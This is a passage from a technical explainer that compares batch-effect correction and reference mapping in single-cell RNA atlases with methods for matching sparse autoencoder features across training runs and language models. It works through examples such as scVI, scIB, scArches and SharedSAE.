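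Stress causes real changes in gene activity, so it can easily be mistaken for a cell state or even a cell type. In the earlier example of intestinal cells, a goblet cell and a Paneth cell were 5.3 apart after scaling and taking logs. If a second laboratory's procedure raises ten stress genes by 2 on the log scale in every cell, goblet cells from the two laboratories will be √(10 × 2²) ≈ 6.3 apart. That is farther apart than a goblet cell and a Paneth cell from the same laboratory. Clustering the cells into two groups would probably separate them by laboratory, and the stress genes would look like marker genes.

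Subtracting each laboratory's average from its data corrects for differences between the laboratories only if both sampled the same mix of cells. If the first has equal numbers of goblet and Paneth cells and the second has only Paneth cells, subtraction places the second laboratory's cells halfway between the first laboratory's two types. A better method has to estimate each laboratory's effect on the data separately from its mix of cells.

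### How scVI separates the cell from its batch

*Deep Generative Modeling for Single-cell Transcriptomics* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) introduced scVI, one of the most widely used methods. Like an SAE, scVI has an encoder and a decoder, but it compresses each cell's data into ten numbers, whereas an SAE expands its input.

The encoder receives a cell's counts and a label for its batch. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, z, and for a scaling factor, l, which reflects how much of the cell's RNA the chemistry captured. The software draws values of z and l from these distributions. The decoder receives z together with the batch label, s, and computes the share of the cell's RNA that should come from each gene. For gene g, the expected count is

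l × ρ_g(z, s),

where ρ_g is that gene's share. The model treats the actual count as a random draw around this value, with some extra probability of a zero for technical reasons.

With x for the cell's counts, training makes the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over all the cells:

E[log p(x | z, l, s)] − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q(l | x, s) ‖ p(l)).

The first term is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the actual counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distributions, q, are from fixed default distributions, p. For each number in the code, the default is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The KL term therefore penalizes any information the code carries about the cell.

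This cost is what pushes the batch out of the code. For one number with mean μ and variance σ², it is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A number that carries no information keeps the default mean and variance and adds no penalty. Suppose the encoder used one number to record the laboratory, with a mean of 2 for the first laboratory, −2 for the second, and a variance of 0.25. This would add a penalty of about 2.3 for every cell. The decoder already has the batch label, so its predictions would be no better, and training would remove the redundant number. Without the label, the benefit of predicting ten stress genes correctly could easily outweigh the penalty, and the code would record the laboratory.

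Lopez and colleagues tested this on 27,499 bipolar cells from mouse retinas, in two batches. scVI mixed the batches better than two older methods and kept cells of each known subtype together. A version without the batch label mixed the batches poorly. Analysts can cluster cells by their codes. To compare gene activity, they can decode each code under every batch label and average the results.

The penalty discourages batch information in the codes, but Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the codes may still correlate with the batch. They considered adding another penalty that makes the codes from different batches follow the same distribution, but decided against it for this work, noting that it assumes every batch contains the same biology. For the laboratory that had only Paneth cells, this penalty would push some of their codes towards those of goblet cells.

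### Harmony and nearest-neighbour matching

Korsunsky, Millard and colleagues (2019) introduced Harmony in *Fast, sensitive, and accurate integration of single cell data with Harmony*. The method starts from principal components and has no decoder. It gives each cell partial membership in several clusters, penalising clusters dominated by one batch. Within each cluster, it compares each batch's centre with the overall centre. It then shifts every cell by an average of these differences, weighted by the cell's memberships, and repeats the process until the clusters stop changing.

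The user decides what counts as a batch. *Deep single-cell decoding of human pancreatic islets* (2026) used Harmony on 66 sets of pancreas cells and adjusted for the donors' sex and ancestry as well as the chemistry. That is reasonable for finding cell types that all donors share, but it would be a poor choice for studying how men's and women's cells differ. Researchers who train one shared dictionary on several language models also have to decide which differences to keep.

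The method of Haghverdi, Lun and colleagues (2018) finds mutual nearest neighbours, pairs of cells from different batches that are each among the other's closest matches, and uses the difference between the two cells to estimate the batch effect. In the example with unequal mixes, the second laboratory's Paneth cells are closer to the first laboratory's Paneth cells (6.3) than to its goblet cells (about 8.2), so the method pairs Paneth cells with Paneth cells and estimates the batch effect correctly. The batches need to share only some of their cell types. The method can still go wrong if the batch effect resembles a difference between cell types, because the closest match may be a cell of the wrong type.

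### When all the patients come from one laboratory

Suppose one laboratory sampled only healthy donors and another only patients. A gene averages 1.0 on the log scale in the first laboratory and 3.0 in the second. If the disease changes the gene by d and the second laboratory's procedure changes it by b, the data establish only that

d + b = 2.

The disease could account for the whole difference or none of it, or it could raise the gene's expression by 3 while the procedure lowers it by 1. Sequencing more cells would measure the difference of 2 more precisely but would not show how much each cause contributed. Statisticians call such a design confounded, and no integration method can separate the two effects.

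The software will still produce a result. If the analyst gives scVI the laboratory as the batch label, the decoder can attribute the whole difference to the label, so the disease tends to disappear from the codes. If the analyst leaves the label out, the codes contain both effects, and the analyst can mistake the laboratory's effect for disease. Lotfollahi, Naghipourfar and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping single-cell data to reference atlases by transfer learning*, therefore treat the choice of batch label and training data as crucial to whether integration removes a disease.

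Real atlases can be partly confounded. Bojović and colleagues describe an atlas of T cells from tumours, with about 400,000 cells from 316 donors. Its makers used the dataset as the batch label, and each of the 35 datasets was a unique combination of study, cancer type and preparation method. Removing differences between datasets could therefore also remove differences between cancer types.

The best solution is for the second laboratory to measure some healthy donors too. If the gene averages 1.5 in them, then b = 0.5 and d = 1.5, provided that the procedure affects healthy and diseased cells equally. Without such controls, an analyst could estimate b from a cell type that the disease is thought not to affect. This assumes that the disease doesn't affect those cells and that the procedure affects every cell type in the same way, and the data can't confirm either assumption.

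### The scIB benchmark

With dozens of integration methods available, biologists often judged them by whether a plot of the combined cells looked right. Luecken and colleagues built a benchmark, scIB, to replace this with measurements. It tests 16 methods on more than 1.2 million cells in 85 batches, most of them from 23 publications. Seven of its 13 tasks use real or simulated RNA counts:

| Task | Cells | Batches | Main difficulty |
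|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 16,382 | 9 | Different protocols |
| Lung | 32,472 | 16 | Different donors, laboratories and parts of the lung |
| Human immune cells | 33,506 | 10 | Blood and bone marrow; similar cell types |
| Human and mouse immune cells | 97,952 | 23 | Two species |
| Mouse brain | 978,734 | 4 | Size; whole cells and nuclei |
| Simulation 1 | 12,097 | 6 | Different mixes of cells |
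| Simulation 2 | 19,318 | 16 | Batches nested within larger batches |

The other six tasks use data on which parts of the DNA are accessible in mouse brain cells. The researchers ran the methods with different preprocessing, which gave up to 68 set-ups per task and 590 attempted runs in all. Beforehand, they labelled the cells in each real batch separately, so the labels did not depend on any of the methods tested.

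They scored the results with 14 metrics in two families. Five measure how well batch effects were removed. Of these, iLISI estimates how many batches are represented among a cell's nearest neighbours, and kBET tests whether the batches appear there in the expected proportions. The other three measure whether cells of one type are connected in the neighbour graph, how much of the variation the batch explains, and how far the batches overlap.

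The other nine metrics measure how well integration preserves biological variation. Six compare the result with the cell-type labels, and two of those focus on types found in few batches. The remaining three test whether integration preserves differences between stages of the cell cycle, the list of most variable genes, and the order of cells along a developmental path.

For each task, the researchers rescaled every metric so that the worst run scored 0 and the best scored 1. They averaged the metrics within each family and combined the two averages:

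overall score = 0.6 × biological conservation + 0.4 × batch removal.

These weights are a judgement and can decide a close comparison. Suppose a cautious method scores 0.9 for conservation and 0.5 for batch removal, while an aggressive one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The cautious method wins by 0.74 to 0.72, but with equal weights it would lose by 0.70 to 0.75.

On the more complex real RNA data, scVI and Scanorama, which matches nearest neighbours, did best among the methods given no cell-type labels. Harmony did well on simpler tasks but usually ranked outside the top third on complex ones. Two neural networks that use cell-type labels, scANVI (an extension of scVI) and scGen, performed well across the tasks, although scGen could not finish the largest one in the four days allowed. The scoring favours these two because most of the conservation metrics depend on the labels they received as input.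 One of the benchmark's authors had also developed scGen.

A general ranking can't determine which method suits a new dataset. *Integrated Transcriptomics Reveals Evolutionary Trajectories and Cell Density‐Dependent Mechanisms in Aldosterone‐Producing Adenomas* (2026), a study of adrenal tumours, compared five methods on its own data and chose Harmony over scVI. Results also depend on the kind of measurement. In scIB, 85% of the integrated results for RNA scored better than the best unintegrated data, but only 27% did for DNA accessibility.

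The benchmark's most important finding for atlas builders is that methods which remove strong batch effects often remove real biological differences too, a fault known as over-correction. In the lung data, the cells that line blood vessels have different functions in the airways and in the tissue where gas exchange happens. Seurat v3 and BBKNN, two methods that favour batch removal, merged the cells from the two locations, while Scanorama kept them apart. Only four methods mixed the species when combining immune cells from humans and mice. Two of those preserved only broad cell types, and a third merged neutrophils, a common white blood cell, with several kinds of immature cell.

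Scaling each gene to the same variance during preprocessing also changed the balance, improving batch removal in 79% of comparisons and worsening conservation in 72%.

Luecken and colleagues recommend BBKNN or Seurat v3 for a broad overview of data with strong batch effects, and Scanorama for finding rare cell types. The right amount of mixing therefore depends on the purpose, which fits the convention view. They also note that species, tissue and location can count as either batch or biology, and suggest considering whether to remove a very strong effect. Instead of removing it, analysts can agree on common labels and compare the raw counts using a statistical model that accounts for batch.

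Over-correction also weakens one of the main arguments for an inventory, which is that the same types recur across laboratories. Cells from several laboratories may form the same clusters after integration because the types recur, or only because the method was built to make the batches overlap. The agreement is more convincing when biologists labelled each batch separately, or when a type found in only one batch remains distinct.

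### Scores that reward poor integration

Metrics for batch removal can't detect over-correction by themselves. A method that gave every cell the same code would mix the batches perfectly but erase all the biological differences between cells, so scIB also needs metrics for how well biology is preserved. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, identify a different problem, which is that a metric can give poorly mixed batches a good score.

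The silhouette was originally a way to judge clusters. For one cell, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other cells in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the cells in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap. To measure batch removal, scIB treats the batches within each cell type as the clusters and subtracts the silhouette's absolute value from 1, so that overlapping batches score close to 1.

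The batch-removal score can miss large differences between batches because b takes only the nearest other batch into account. Suppose two hospitals each supply two samples of one cell type, and each sample counts as a batch. Cells from the same hospital are on average 1 apart, whether they come from the same sample or not, but cells from different hospitals are 10 apart. For every cell, a = 1 and b = 1, so the silhouette is 0 and the batch-removal score is a perfect 1, even though the hospitals don't overlap at all.

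Rautenstrauch and Ohler found this in real data. They took 24,704 bone marrow cells in four samples from two sites and compared three levels of integration with the unintegrated data. The silhouette scores did not rank the results correctly, and some results with stronger batch effects scored better. For a human breast atlas, the scores reversed the correct order. For the Human Lung Cell Atlas, the order was correct but the scores barely differed.

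The silhouette is also used to check that different cell types stay apart. This score rewards compact, round clusters, although a cluster's shape is weak evidence about the biology. In the bone marrow data, the score was almost the same for unintegrated and poorly integrated cells.

They propose a corrected batch score, BRAS, which averages the distance to all the other batches. In the two-hospital example, b becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, the silhouette rises to 6/7, and the batch-removal score falls to about 0.14. (BRAS also measures distance by angle, which this calculation ignores.) To check cell types, they recommend the adjusted Rand index or a similar comparison between clusters and labels. In their tests, the adjusted Rand index also flagged over-correction.

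Their criticism affects only part of scIB's score. Three of its 14 metrics are silhouette scores, which account for about 21% of the overall score under the 60/40 formula when all the metrics apply. Removing them could change a close ranking, but the lung and cross-species examples don't depend on them. The makers of new atlases have begun to respond to the criticism. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers*, used BRAS when choosing a method to combine 754,195 cells from 17 studies. They kept the 60/40 weighting, and also a silhouette score for cell types, which Rautenstrauch and Ohler advise against. They chose scANVI, which again had the advantage of receiving cell-type labels as input.

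### Fitting new cells to a frozen atlas

Integrating everything again for each new sample is slow, requires access to all the original data and can change the atlas positions of cells that biologists have already labelled. Reference mapping avoids these problems by keeping the atlas fixed and fitting only the new cells to it.

Lotfollahi and colleagues developed scArches for atlases built with scVI and similar networks. Such a network has one input for each batch, so it has no input for a new study. scArches adds one to both the encoder and the decoder, and trains only the weights that connect these new inputs to the first layer of each. If those layers have 128 units each, scArches trains 256 new weights. A hospital can download the network and fit the new weights to its own samples without sharing patients' data. In tests on immune, pancreas and brain cells, mapping new data onto a reference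 built from about two-thirds of the batches scored about as well as integrating all the batches at once.

One of their tests also bears on whether cell types recur. They removed alpha cells, which make the hormone glucagon, from three pancreas datasets and built a reference from the remaining cells. When they mapped two other datasets that did contain alpha cells onto this reference, the alpha cells from both formed a single separate cluster. This is better evidence of recurrence than agreement after ordinary integration, because the reference had no alpha cells for the new ones to be matched to. But alpha cells are common and distinctive. In other tests, rare types that made up less than about 0.5% of the data could end up mixed with other cells.

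scArches labels a new cell by a weighted vote among its nearest neighbours in the reference, with closer neighbours counting for more. The uncertainty is the share of the vote that did not go to the winning label, and the software marks the cell as unknown if this exceeds 50%. A cell with 45% of the vote for goblet, 35% for Paneth and 20% for stem cell would be marked unknown. In a test with 90,120 mouse cells, about 84% of the labels were correct. The researchers had left the trachea out of the reference, and most of the tracheal cells had high uncertainty.

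The vote can miss a new cell type, though. If a cell's nearest neighbours are all goblet cells, the uncertainty is zero however far away they are. The treeArches method of Michielsen and colleagues therefore also rejects a cell if it is unusually far from its neighbours or if compressing and rebuilding its data leaves a large error. When they switched off all three checks, the method classified red blood cells as a subtype of a group of T cells, B cells and natural killer cells.

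*Efficient and precise single-cell reference atlas mapping with Symphony* (Kang, Nathan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that does the same job for atlases built with Harmony. Symphony stores a summary of the reference, including the principal component weights and cluster centres. It places a new cell in the same space, computes its partial membership in each cluster and removes the new study's batch effect without moving the reference cells. Mapping 10,000 cells onto a reference of 500,000 took about one second, while running Harmony on all of them took 80 minutes. In one set of tests, Symphony left about 14% of cells unclassified when using an optional rule that at least four of a cell's five nearest neighbours must agree on its label.

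Kang and colleagues show that Symphony gives the same result as running Harmony on the reference and new data together if three conditions hold: the reference already contains every cell state in the new data, the new dataset is much smaller than the reference, and the two share no batches. The first condition fails whenever a disease creates a new kind of cell, which is often what researchers are looking for.

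Lotfollahi and colleagues tested scArches in such a case. They built a reference from 154,723 cells from blood, bone marrow and normal lungs, then mapped 62,469 cells from the lungs of healthy people and of patients with moderate or severe COVID-19. Macrophages that normally live in the lung grouped with their counterparts in the reference. Macrophages that had developed from recently arrived blood cells formed a separate group and came mainly from severe cases. Because the network's training included no COVID-19 samples, it had not learned to treat the disease as a batch effect to remove.

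A separate group of cells isn't always new biology. scArches is unlikely to remove a batch effect stronger than those in its training data, so an unfamiliar protocol could produce a group that looks like an effect of disease. In the COVID-19 study, the healthy volunteers provide a check, because their lung macrophages matched the reference even though they came from the same study as the patients' cells. If the study had sampled only patients, the new macrophages would have been much harder to distinguish from a laboratory effect.

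## Matching concepts across training runs and models

Two SAE dictionaries can differ because the models differ, or only because researchers trained the SAEs differently. Atlas builders have the same problem, but interpretability researchers have a large advantage because they can run two language models on the same sentence and get pairs of activations that correspond exactly. Sequencing destroys a cell, so two laboratories can never measure the same one, and atlas builders have to use integration methods to estimate which cells correspond.

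### What counts as a batch

| What differs | What stays the same | Closest counterpart in cell data |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values (the seed) | Model, layer and text | Retraining the network that compresses the cells |
| Text used to train the SAE | Model and layer | Sampling a different mix of cells |
| Layer | Model and text | Sampling another part of the same organ |
| Tokenizer, which cuts text into words and word fragments | Text | Sequencing protocol |
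| Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model | Architecture and most of the training | Disease or drug treatment |
| Model family | Text | Species |

A difference in seed is the clearest batch effect, because the model itself has not changed. Researchers can treat differences due to fine-tuning or model family either as batch effects or as real differences to study, depending on their question, just as they can with species and tissue in a cell atlas.

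The effect of fine-tuning depends on the training method and the model, so a matching method can't subtract one uniform effect. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained small models from three families towards preferred answers, using six methods on each. They tested how well a simple classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the model's activations. KTO and GRPO made this easier, while DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three families.

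The training text matters because an SAE can only learn concepts that come up in it. Hussein and colleagues, for example, attributed the many programming latents in their map to the training text. The training text may also affect how well repeated runs agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which SAEs agreed better across seeds when they trained on text the model itself had written.

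Dictionaries can also agree because they were trained from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 with good results, and the shared seed may explain some of that agreement.

### Two dictionaries for one model

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which detect a concept, and once on the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

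By this rule, two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 42% of their latents when trained on the small research model Pythia 160M with 32,768 latents each. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B and again differing only in seed, shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

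Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the latent was active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was active on stray characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that other SAE would have had no catalogue entry for the country names.

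Gerasimov and colleagues measured the same thing one latent at a time. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent i in one of these SAEs, they estimated a reappearance probability,

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N,

where N is the number of other SAEs (95) and Xᵢ is the number of those that contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with latent i's. A latent with a match in 93 of the other SAEs has a probability of 0.98, and one with a match in four has 0.04. The average was about 0.75.

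That average is also the share of latents expected to reappear in a second SAE, so it can be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%. Part of the gap comes from the matching rule, because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder directions. They also let several latents share a partner, but both teams found that this makes almost no difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for the same SAEs on Pythia 70M. Up to 10% of latents had a close match by decoder direction, but fewer than 2% met the stricter rule. In a second set of SAEs, the figures were about 50% and 35%.

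Dictionary size probably explains some of the rest. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and their Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents as the GPT-2 ones. Training length can't explain the gap with Pythia, because longer training increases overlap and Paulo and Belrose trained the Pythia SAEs on about eight times as much text as Gerasimov and colleagues used. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two set-ups, so we don't know how much each contributes. Published figures for what sounds like the same quantity, the share of latents a second run would find again, range from under 2% to more than 90%. The highest figures come from earlier work, cited by Paulo and Belrose, on smaller GPT-2 dictionaries of an older design, ReLU.

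Jedryszek and Crook raised the strict figure from under 2% to about 35% by adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty also left about 90% of the latents permanently inactive, and the 35% is a share of only the latents that stayed active. In the case where they report how many stayed active (1,699 of 16,384), the number of shared latents would have risen from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

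### Unstable latents in a stable region

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

To test how much stable and unstable latents matter, the researchers switched off random groups of each. Unstable latents are active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. The SAE's reconstruction barely got worse without the unstable latents, and GPT-2's next-word predictions became only a little worse when this reduced reconstruction replaced the model's own activations. Removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage.

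The two groups also differ in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. So the unstable latents are mostly about spelling and punctuation. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know what GPT-2 mainly does, but less so for anyone building a safety catalogue, because the masking tests average over ordinary text. A concept that comes up once in 100,000 tokens has almost no effect on the score, however much it matters when it does come up.

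Taken together, the unstable latents were more predictable than any one of them. Their directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and roughly the same dimensions in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has three latents with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

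The directions in each set have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The highest similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 2/3, just below the 0.7 cut-off, so none of the three latents counts as reappearing. Yet the two SAEs' sets span the same three-dimensional space, using different axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and crowded the other 20 into a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always found the 80, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, though they don't claim it is the only cause. The result fits what Bhalla and colleagues found about weekdays and colours, since a loop or a surface has no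 natural axes and two SAEs can divide it differently without either being wrong.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the SAE's design. With about 60 latents active at a time, the older ReLU design had almost no unstable latents (0.3%) but explained only 83% of the variance. TopK explained 89%, but 10% of its latents were unstable. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, explained almost as much as TopK (88%) with only 3% unstable. Training a TopK SAE for longer reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

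As a control, the team trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents were stable across runs, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A good description is therefore no substitute for checking that a latent reappears. But a latent that reappears can still be wrong, because the sparsity penalty favors absorption in every run. A hundred SAEs could all have a "starts with S" latent that misses the word "short".

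Researchers can also combine SAEs from different training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, initialised a new SAE with those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Kotliar and colleagues used much the same method to form their consensus gene programmes.

### One dictionary for several models

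Matching dictionaries after training works worse across models than across seeds, because both the models and the SAEs differ. The alternative is to train one dictionary on several models at once. The crosscoder is the earliest method of this kind for language models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply it to models with different architectures.

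A crosscoder reads the activations of two models, A and B, on the same text. Each model has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the two results and keeps the strongest latents. Each model also has its own decoder, so every latent has two directions, dᴬ and dᴮ. Their lengths show which model the latent serves:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖).

A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A. A crosscoder's separate decoders serve the same purpose as the batch label in scVI, which lets one decoder produce different output for each laboratory.

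Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the idea to four models of one to two billion parameters, each from a different family: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They first had to match activations to the same text, because one tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Their software moves through all four token sequences in parallel. Where the tokens differ, it keeps extending the window with the shortest text until all four contain the same text, then records each model's activation at the last token of its window. In 93% of cases each window was a single token. The rare failures were long strings of digits and scripts such as Khmer.

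Each model's encoder then gives a strength for every one of the 32,768 latents in the common list. Writing aₘ for model m's strengths, the software adds up normalised votes,

a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖,

and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. The division matters because typical activation sizes in these models differ by a factor of about a thousand. Suppose that there are just two models and three latents, with strengths (300, 400, 0) in one model and (4, 0, 3) in the other. The raw total is highest for latent 2, which only the larger-scale model uses. After normalisation the votes are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), and latent 1, which both models use, wins with 1.4. In an early version without this step, Gemma had 93% of the voting power.

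Each model's decoder has to rebuild that model's activation from its own strengths on the chosen latents, and also from each of the other models' strengths after rescaling. With E for the squared error relative to the squared length of the activation, the main part of the loss for M models is

L = (1/M) Σ E(xₘ, x̂ₘ) + (1/M(M − 1)) Σ E(xₙ, x̂ₘ→ₙ),

where x̂ₘ→ₙ is model n's activation rebuilt from model m's strengths, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different models. This second term pushes latent 500, say, to have the same meaning in every model. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model picks the latents alone, so that people can later use the dictionary with a single model.

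The table compares the result with four separate SAEs of the same size, one for each model. The SharedSAE figures are for one model choosing latents by itself.

| Measure | Separate SAEs | SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (average) | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Next-word performance recovered when the reconstruction replaces the activations | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Correlation of a latent's strength between two models (median) | 0.43 | 0.79 |
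| Overlap in the 50 places where a latent is strongest in two models (median) | 13.5 | 31.5 |

For the last two rows, Ognev and colleagues paired each latent in one separate SAE with the most correlated latent in another. Even two SAEs trained on the same model, Qwen3, from different seeds reached a correlation of only 0.77. The common dictionary therefore matches four different models about as well as this pairing matches two runs on one model.

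One latent in the shared dictionary is active on the word "free", about 50 times in 100,000 tokens, and its 15 strongest activations in a held-out sample were in the same 15 places in all four models. Sharing a dictionary saves considerable labour, since four separate dictionaries would have 131,072 latents to describe. The models share a list of entries, but each entry has a different direction in each model, as in a crosscoder.

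### Adding a model to a fixed dictionary

New language models appear every few weeks, so a catalogue that needs retraining for each one would keep changing. Ognev and colleagues therefore freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder and decoder for the new model, much as scArches fits new cells to a frozen atlas. During this training, the latents that the original models select for each piece of text serve as the reference.

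They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and adding it afterwards, and by adding three models that were not in the original training. The method explained 97% to 101% as much variance in the added models as their own separate SAEs did. One of them, Qwen3.5, has an unusual architecture in which most layers use a different form of attention, the mechanism that passes information between words. The method needed training in which latents were chosen using the new model alone. Without this training, the figure for Qwen3.5 was only 43%.

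The resemblance to scArches has limits. In the earlier example, scArches had only 256 new weights to fit, so a new dataset could shift the cells' positions but hardly change what those positions meant. A new encoder and decoder for a model with 2,048-dimensional activations have about 134 million weights, so good reconstruction alone would be weak evidence that the entries kept their meaning. Better evidence is that each latent's strength in the added models correlated with its strength in the original ones as closely (0.79) as when all of the models had trained together.

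Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, avoid training altogether. They use Gemma 2 2B with a labelled Gemma Scope dictionary as the atlas, and pass the same 500,000 texts through it and through a new model. This gives two tables with a row for each text: Aₛ, with a column for each neuron in the new model, and A꜀, with a column for each atlas latent. They then look for the matrix T that minimises

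‖Aₛ − A꜀Tᵀ‖², subject to TTᵀ = I.

The condition, known as orthogonal Procrustes, allows T to rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, like turning a transparent map until its towns lie over those on another map. Each row of T then describes one of the new model's neurons in terms of labelled atlas concepts.

To test the map, Puri and colleagues translated 100 atlas latents into GPT-2 and several Qwen, Mistral and Llama models, then ranked new texts by how strongly they matched each translation. The AUROC, the chance that a text activating the atlas latent ranks above one that doesn't, was between 0.81 and 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49, far above the 0.05 expected from guessing. Even so, more than half of the highly ranked texts typically didn't activate the atlas latent.

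Another test used 454 neurons that had reliable descriptions, all from a Llama model. For each neuron, the team fed texts about its concept to the atlas, translated the result and checked where the right neuron ranked. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always comes first, was 0.97. Ordinary linear regression, which can stretch the space, scored 0.03. About 50,000 texts were enough to keep most of the translation quality.

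Symphony is the nearest equivalent for cells, because it also places new data in a stored reference without training a network. Both methods need little computation, but they lose some information. When Ognev and colleagues used a similar linear map to attach models to their own dictionary, the reconstructions explained only 67% to 69% as much variance as separate SAEs. An atlas map is therefore good for finding a known concept in a new model, but not for accounting for everything the model represents. It provides no label for a concept missing from the atlas, just as Symphony provides none for a new cell state.

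These methods work only if different models represent things in similar ways. Puri and colleagues appeal to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that sufficiently large models converge on similar representations of the world. Researchers still disagree about how far this is true.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, provide evidence both for and against convergence. They built a common activation space in which a single SAE serves five models, and added one of the five, OLMo 2, after freezing the rest. Given one model's vector for a piece of text, they could pick out another model's vector for the same text from 3,600 options more than 99% of the time. But they had selected the models beforehand by fitting a linear map from each candidate model to Llama 3.2 3B and running a similar matching test. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most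 5%, and they kept only the high scorers. If all models were converging gradually, we would expect some scores in between. The failed maps could have a technical cause, such as a few enormous activation values, but until somebody explains them, the evidence for convergence comes from models chosen because they align with Llama 3.2 3B.

### Does training for agreement create it?

SharedSAE's loss rewards agreement between models, so it could be creating some of the agreement that SharedSAE finds, as over-correction can in a cell atlas. When Ognev and colleagues removed the term that makes each model's strengths rebuild the others' activations in an early run, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The term therefore creates some agreement, but most of it remained without the term. The test was imperfect because the models were still choosing latents jointly.

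The agreement could also come from the dictionary's training text. To test this, the team ran the dictionary on Wikipedia, which it had not been trained on, and the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.72. They conclude that the agreement is a property of the models. The result supports this for the entries already in the dictionary, but an SAE trained on Wikipedia from the start might have learned different ones.

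In another check, they built three artificial models from 512 known concepts. The common dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs matched afterwards did, and it failed, as it should, when the models had nothing in common. Real models probably lie between these extremes, with most concepts shared and a few unique to each model.

A crosscoder may miss the few concepts that only one model represents. If it has room for one more latent, a concept that both models represent might reduce each model's error by 1, for a total of 2, while an equally strong concept in only one model would reduce the total by 1. The concept in only one model would have to occur twice as often to reduce the error as much. The disadvantage is greater with SharedSAE's four models, because a concept common to all four reduces the error in four models instead of one. The training steps in which one model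 alone selects the latents partly offset this.

Ognev and colleagues looked for latents that remained private to one model. They started with 66 candidates that one model used and that correlated weakly or not at all with the other models, then checked whether the other models responded where these latents were strongest. They clearly did in 41 cases, and weakly in one. Of the remaining 24 latents, which make up 0.07% of the dictionary, 21 belonged to Gemma, the model with the unusually large activations. This may mean that the four models have almost no concepts of their own, or that private concepts failed to get a latent. In the second case, those concepts would be part of the roughly three percentage points of variance that separate SAEs explain and SharedSAE doesn't.

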